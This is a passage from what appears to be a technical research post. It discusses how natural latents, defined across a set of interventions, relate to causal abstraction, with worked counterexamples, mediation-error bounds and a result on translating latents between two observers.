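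To join the theories, we would first have to define when a variable is natural across a set of interventions. A reasonable definition is that, after every intervention in the set, the same two functions compute Λ, one from X₁ and the other from X₂, and Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂. A theorem joining the theories would give conditions under which such a variable belongs to a causal abstraction and affects some outcome Y, and conditions under which a variable in a causal abstraction is natural in this sense. None of the works above proves this theorem in general, but parts of it follow easily from the definitions.

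The choice of interventions matters. In the network whose inert units n₁ and n₂ both store the bit F, F remains an exact natural latent however we change the inputs, but it never affects the output. To find out what F does, we have to change the units themselves. Overwriting only one of them destroys the redundancy, so the interventions have to give both units values that agree.

Suppose an experimenter does this at random, giving every pair of values that agree about Λ some chance of being chosen. If Λ mediates between the pair and Y in this experiment, then all pairs with the same Λ have the same effect on Y, which is what the commuting condition requires.

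This also holds approximately and connects the two ways of measuring error. The mediation error I(X₁, X₂; Y | Λ) equals the average KL divergence between the true distribution of Y after an intervention and the prediction from Λ alone. By a standard inequality, an error of 0.01 bits means that, averaged over interventions, the predicted probability of any event is wrong by at most about 6 percentage points. The error can be much larger for rare interventions. The same calculation works for a single observable. In the adder, if we set x and y at random, the error for S is zero when the output is x + y + z and 0.25 bits when it is x + 2y + z.

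A latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂ may not mediate between the pair and Y. Let F, a and b be independent bits, with X₁ = (F, a), X₂ = (F, b) and Y = F + a. F is an exact natural latent between X₁ and X₂, whatever the bits' probabilities. But setting F to 1 makes Y either 1 or 2, depending on a. The high-level model must therefore also include the variable a, and comparing X₁ with X₂ would not reveal this. A joint theorem has to include the outcome Y in the mediation condition or explain why it can be left out.

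For the converse, suppose a high-level variable V influences two separate parts of a system, each of which depends only on V and its own independent noise. If the value of V can also be determined from either part alone, then V is an exact natural latent between them. V remains a natural latent after any intervention on V or its causes, because such interventions don't change how the parts respond to V. The advertisement and the groups of voters come close to meeting these conditions. The conditions are sufficient, but they don't cover every natural latent, and they don't explain why a trained network would store a variable this way.

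Interventions also complicate the translation between Alice's and Bob's latents. If Alice and Bob agree about what happens after each intervention, Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies to each one separately, so Alice can compute her natural latent from Bob's latent. But the translation might not stay the same, because Bob's latent could equal F in ordinary runs and 1 − F after some intervention and still mediate in both cases.

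This can't happen under the causal assumption that the interventions can change Bob's latent but not how X₁ and X₂ respond to it. Bob's latent then mediates between X₁ and X₂ in the combined data from all the interventions, and Alice's latent is still redundant there. Applying the translation theorem to the combined data therefore gives a single translation that works for every intervention. This result is stronger than either theory's alone, because causal abstraction doesn't guarantee that Bob has the concept, and the original theorem doesn't guarantee that the translation still works after the system changes.

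Real networks are harder cases because the assumptions hold only approximately and the division into parts is unclear. A joint theorem for them would need error bounds that remain useful for rare interventions. It would also need some causal information from the start, since natural latents alone can't distinguish the two wirings of n₁ and n₂.
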